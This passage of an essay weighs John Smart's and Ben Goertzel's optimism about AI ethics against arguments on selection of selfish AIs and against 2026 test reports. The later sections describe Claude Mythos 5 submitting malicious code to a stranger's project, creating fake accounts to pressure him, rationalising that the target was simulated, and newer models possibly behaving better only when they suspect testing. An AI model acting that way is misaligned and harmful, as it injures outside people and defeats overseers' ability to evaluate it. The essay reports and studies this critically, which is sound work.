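In February 2004, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had warmly praised *Creating Friendly AI*, took up some of these questions in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (Goertzel, 2004). He recommended the "more radical ideas" of both Yudkowsky and Smart to his readers. He argued mostly with Yudkowsky and mentioned Smart only in passing, but parts of the essay are close to Smart's thinking.

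Goertzel relied mainly on the idea of an attractor, a pattern that a changing system tends to settle into from many different starting points. He suggested that a moderate level of compassion is a "universal attractor", one that turns up in many kinds of system. In a small tribe, each member is more likely to survive if the others are alive and healthy, so members benefit from being kind even to people they aren't related to. He found it harder to see how compassion would evolve in a large modern society, but he suspected that a society without it would collapse into anarchy and then into tribes, where compassion would evolve again.

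This explains how interdependence could lead to ethics. But it has the weakness shown by the calculation above, because it relies on the members of a small tribe being roughly equal and unable to do without one another easily. Goertzel claimed only that moderate compassion would arise this way, and a moderately compassionate superintelligence might not be compassionate enough.

Goertzel wanted AI to follow a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximizing happiness, growth and choice. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included choice because an AI that valued only happiness and growth might painlessly destroy unhappy minds and replace them with better ones. But if two beings' choices conflicted, the AI would side with the one whose choice led to more happiness and growth. Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee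 people the chance to go on living as they do now.

This shows that the forecast that AI will be more ethical than humans is ambiguous. An AI could sincerely follow a demanding moral theory and conclude that the matter in our bodies should be used for something better. Smart presumably meant an ethics that includes kindness to humans, but an AI could take morality more seriously than we do without being kind to us.

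Goertzel objected that Friendly AI's values would not survive an AI repeatedly rewriting itself. Yudkowsky hoped to preserve "humaneness", roughly the qualities that people wish they had, such as empathy and fairness. Goertzel thought this was too messy and too specifically human to last, and expected a simple, abstract principle to have a better chance. He called this an intuition and proposed testing it on simple self-modifying systems.

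One difficulty is that some bad principles are simple too. Goertzel himself thought that a lust for power would probably survive repeated rewriting. He was not very worried, because he expected an AI to have such a lust only if somebody programmed it in. But an AI could be dangerous without wanting power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to keep the cars moving, because its reasoning does not include the idea that this is bad.

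Although Goertzel believed that some compassion tends to arise by itself, he did not propose to rely on it. He wanted researchers to experiment first with AI less capable than humans, and to share what they learned with the public. If self-modifying AI then looked too dangerous, he wanted them to build a stable "AI Big Brother" to prevent anyone from creating it while research continued slowly. If the risk looked acceptable, he thought they should teach the AI ethics directly and build ethical principles into its design.

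## Smart's later view and the record of language models

Goertzel didn't want to rely on compassion arising by itself. Smart was more confident that it would, and over the next two decades he broadened his reasons for thinking so. He also changed his mind about which machines this confidence applied to.

### Network ethics

In *The Goodness of the Universe*, a 2021 essay on the website Centauri Dreams, Smart argued that "a largely hidden but ever-growing network ethics and empathy" holds civilizations together. He thought it grows with the complexity of the leading networks. He counted all of life as a network, because organisms constantly exchange genes and signals, and he counted a civilization as one too. He claimed that well-built networks always progress, even though individuals and groups come and go. He expected machine-based life to form a better network than biological life, and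 so to be more ethical, empathic and self-constrained.

Smart read Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* and Rutger Bregman's *Humankind* as evidence that people have become more constrained toward the good over history. He admitted that the reasons are unclear. Wealth, literacy and government also grew over much of that history, so the trend alone doesn't show that complexity was the cause. Some complex networks have also done enormous harm, including the shipping, credit and insurance networks that linked four continents and supported the Atlantic slave trade. Smart conceded that "there is little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs", but he thought them worth arguing.

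Smart was also more cautious in practice than in theory. He wrote the essay after the death of Alexander Zaitsev, an astronomer who had sent radio messages to nearby stars without asking permission. Zaitsev believed that anyone able to receive them would be better than us. Smart shared much of that belief, but he preferred the position of the writer David Brin, who wanted an international debate before anyone sent more. Holding a debate first is a sensible way to treat a belief with so little science behind it, and it would suit AI equally well.

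Smart had compared the growing goodness of networks to the way organisms become more stable as they mature. A reader named Alex, who raised several objections in the comments, pointed out that a maturing brain loses connections, so the adult's brain is more predictable but less complex. Smart agreed about the lost connections and said he had meant regulatory stability. This answer preserves the comparison with organisms but creates a problem for network ethics. If stability can rise while complexity falls, we need to know whether ethics depends on stability or complexity, and Smart gave no way to measure either.

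Alex also noted that western civilization took more than a thousand years to recover from the fall of Rome. Smart replied that the network had survived. Monks spread practical techniques, water wheels multiplied across Europe, and scientific work moved to the Middle East. He said that even mass extinctions, which destroyed most species, destroyed very little of life's core genetic diversity. This is a decent argument that knowledge is hard to destroy. But as the extinctions show, a network can flourish even if most of its members die out, so its progress doesn't mean that people will do well in it.

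Smart refined the claim in one of his replies, saying that some moral instincts, such as reciprocity, develop in all normal humans, while most moral traits appear only in a majority, and well-built societies police the people who lack them. He therefore expected advanced minds to be good on average, with the others restraining the exceptions. For AI, this works only if no exception can overpower the others. The same need for rough parity limits cooperation in repeated games.

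### Which machines the optimism covers

By 2022 Smart was writing a seven-part online series, *Natural Alignment*, with Nakul Gupta. According to the summary Danaylov (2022) published with the interview *Danko Nikolic and John Smart on AI, Practopoiesis, and Autopoiesis*, they argued that smarter, wiser and safer AI will require both "deep Neuromimicry" and "deep Biomimicry". Neuromimicry means copying brains, and biomimicry includes artificial development, in which a compact code grows into a full system as genes grow into a body. Ordinary neural networks already imitate the brain loosely, so "deep" signals a closer imitation.

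In January 2025 Smart put the thesis even more strongly, writing that the "only way" to build advanced AI that people could trust to act on its own was to recreate the intelligence, emotion, immunity and ethics that evolutionary development had programmed into us. He valued emotion because it resolves the impasses that human logic constantly runs into. He described the ethics to be copied as deeply prosocial but also deeply competitive, and didn't explain how to copy the prosocial part without too much of the competitive part.

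Taken literally, this thesis limits Smart's optimism to AI built in the biological way. Today's language models don't closely copy brains or biological development, so someone who accepts the thesis should expect them to be untrustworthy when they act on their own.

About a year later, in an essay on resilience, Smart (2026) was much more reassuring about existing systems. He called AI "a new, natural, network layer of life" and wrote that "we are domesticating our machines", selecting the ones that are symbiotic with us and retiring the rest. He reasoned that rogue AIs are useless to the emerging network, so the forces that create new abilities also create new accountability. He wrote that AIs increasingly audit one another for bias and deception, as immune cells patrol a body. He thought ethics was "already emerging in our primitive AI collectives".

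These positions are hard to combine. Smart still held that only mimicking nature could secure AI, but he now applied this to the ecosystem around the machine rather than to its internal design. He didn't say why present models no longer needed to copy biology deeply. Perhaps he now thought that a network could be safe even if many of its members were not. That would fit his advice never to let a single AI make a critical decision, and to pause if two competing AIs disagree. The advice is good but limited, because models trained on much the same text may agree on the same mistake.

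### How training differs from evolution and growth

To train a language model, software measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text, then uses calculus to work out how a tiny change in each of its billions of internal numbers would affect the error. It adjusts every number at once by the rule

new number = old number − (step size × slope of the error).

This is gradient descent. Evolution has no slope to follow. Variants arise, and each one succeeds or fails as a whole. In a model with a billion numbers, a small step in a random direction typically changes the error by only about 1/30,000 as much as an equally long step straight downhill (one divided by the square root of a billion), and half of the random steps increase the error. This is a large part of why developers train language models by gradient descent rather than by an evolutionary method.

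Training a language model is more like learning within a lifetime than like evolution. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that the brain updates twice per second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection completes one round. But a baby starts with drives from earlier rounds of selection, such as hunger and attachment to its parents. A language model inherits no such drives, and its developers decide what to reward.

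A language model also doesn't grow the way an embryo does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genes can't list every connection and instead guide a process of growth. As an example, Smart said in 2021 that fewer than 5 percent of the cells in a developing brain have fixed destinations. These form a framework, and the rest wire themselves up locally within it. The engineers of a language model specify its whole layout, and training then sets the strength of each connection directly. Smart may be right that growing a system from a compact code would make it more robust, but no leading AI works that way, so there is no record to check this against.

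Some current AI systems do use evolutionary search. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses language models to write variations on a program, scores them automatically and builds on the best. This is close to the evolutionary computation that Smart praised in 2003. But AlphaEvolve evolves programs for particular tasks, and people choose how to score them. It doesn't evolve the values of the language models that write the variations.

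Smart's 2025 essay also did not consider that AI might acquire morality without evolving it. Language models learn from text written by humans, who did evolve emotions and ethics, so they can pick up a good deal of human morality from it. They can also pick up deceit from the same text.

The biological thesis has been a poor guide to the pace of progress. In 2021 Smart thought general AI was "still many decades away". In January 2025 he expected ten years of incremental improvement, citing Max Bennett's *A Brief History of Intelligence*, and thought that truly self-improving AI would first require discoveries in neuroscience and genetics. Thirteen months later OpenAI reported that a version of its GPT-5.3-Codex model had helped debug its own training, and Smart concluded that self-improvement had begun.

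In the same essay, Smart cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, that the cost of machine "thinking" had fallen 40- to 100-fold a year over the past five years. Cheaper thinking isn't necessarily better, but both reports are evidence against a slow decade, and neither advance required new biology. Smart deserves some credit for changing his mind quickly. His claim that *trustworthy* AI needs the biological route could still be true.

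### Natural selection or domestication

Smart's comparison with domestication bears on an existing dispute over whether competition will favor selfish AIs, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that it will. Natural selection needs variation, traits that persist from one version to the next, and differences in how well the variants spread. Competing companies supply all three. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to do better, and other companies will copy it even if none of them wants a selfish AI.

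Hendrycks doubted that cooperation would protect people, partly because reciprocity works only between rough equals, a condition Yudkowsky had pointed to. He added that selection for helping relatives would lead AIs to favor other AIs.

He took seriously the idea that smarter AIs might be more moral, but noted that this would keep humans safe only if three things are true: reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AI acts on them. If each has an independent 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is about 51 percent.

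In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accepted that blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures but denied that AI faces blind selection. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they leave, but breeders often wanted meek dogs and killed or stopped breeding the aggressive ones. They thought the main question was who controls reproduction, and at present people decide which AI systems to develop and release. Market competition needn't undermine that control. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators insisted on it. Boudry and Friederich admitted that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many uses and its developers don't understand well how it works.

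Domestication is the better description of AI today, but it is less reassuring than Smart thought. People bred fighting dogs, and Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Domestication also requires people to stay in control, but Smart wrote in the same 2026 essay that the best networks are always largely "out of control". House cats mostly choose their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated. AIs that copied and modified themselves without human supervision could become fully feral. Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about the danger in that case.

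An AI might also hide its selfishness from the people selecting it. Boudry and Friederich answer that this objection assumes the AI is already selfish. Their reply is fair, but a model could learn to recognize tests and behave better during them without being selfish.

### What models did in tests

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether AI agents could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. The agents had access to the open internet, and some safety filters were disabled, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and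 created fake accounts to pressure the stranger into accepting it. AISI (2026) said no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

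Mythos 5 often justified its actions by claiming that the target was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported a conclusion that let the model continue. They thought the model was probably driven by a tendency to complete assigned tasks, though their evidence for this was indirect. If so, it caused harm without being selfish in Hendrycks's sense. Developers who select for persistence may produce models that are too persistent.

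The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
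| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

These results count against the simple claim that better learners are more ethical. OpenAI's models attacked more often as they became more capable, and so did Anthropic's from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero may partly reflect a lack of skill, since its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles when it stopped. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs its output described the results it received as fabricated.

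Smart's idea of domestication would predict the fall from 60 percent to 0.3 percent between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. However, the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2 percent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, selection may have produced models that behave well when they think they are being tested. None of the eight models was built in the biological way, so the study can't test Smart's 2025 thesis directly, but its results fit his warning that other kinds of AI would not be trustworthy.

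### Knowing what is right and doing it

Yudkowsky had distinguished between an AI that can learn what is right and one that wants to do it, and Mythos 5 was not the only model that could tell what was right without acting on it. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with seven models, and six of them often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what the models said and what they did in just three: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 percent of the attacking runs included any explicit thought about harm.

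The researchers suspected that Mythos 5's alignment training, which is meant to make it act as people intend, carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not check this without details of the training.

The reasons models gave for holding back in the 100 scenarios are more encouraging. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, but the other five mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. So a model can sometimes act on ethical reasons without deeply copying biological emotion or immunity, although awareness of being tested may have helped.

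### Ethics in groups of agents

Smart's claim about network ethics concerns groups of AIs, so tests of single models can't settle it. He thought ethics was already emerging among AIs, but he described no experiment showing this. There is also a general reason to doubt that it will emerge just from connecting agents that each serve a different person.

The difficulty arises even if every agent is loyal and competent. Suppose ten people share a fishery, and an extra boat earns its owner $10 but costs each of the ten, including the owner, $2 in lost fish. A personal agent calculates a gain of $8 for its owner and recommends the boat. If all ten agents do this, each owner earns $10 and loses $20. An agent serving the whole group would advise against the boats, because each one brings in $10 and costs the group $20.

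This is a problem for Smart's hope that personal AIs will make society fairer and more cooperative. He did expect large central AIs to restrain them, and the fishery shows why personal AIs need some restraint.

Smart could reasonably reply that one shared limit on boats would solve the problem, which fits his 95/5 rule, in which a little central control steers a mostly decentralized system. The agents might negotiate the limit themselves, as in his valuecosm. But each owner would still gain $8 by breaking it, so somebody has to enforce it, and connecting the agents doesn't do that by itself.
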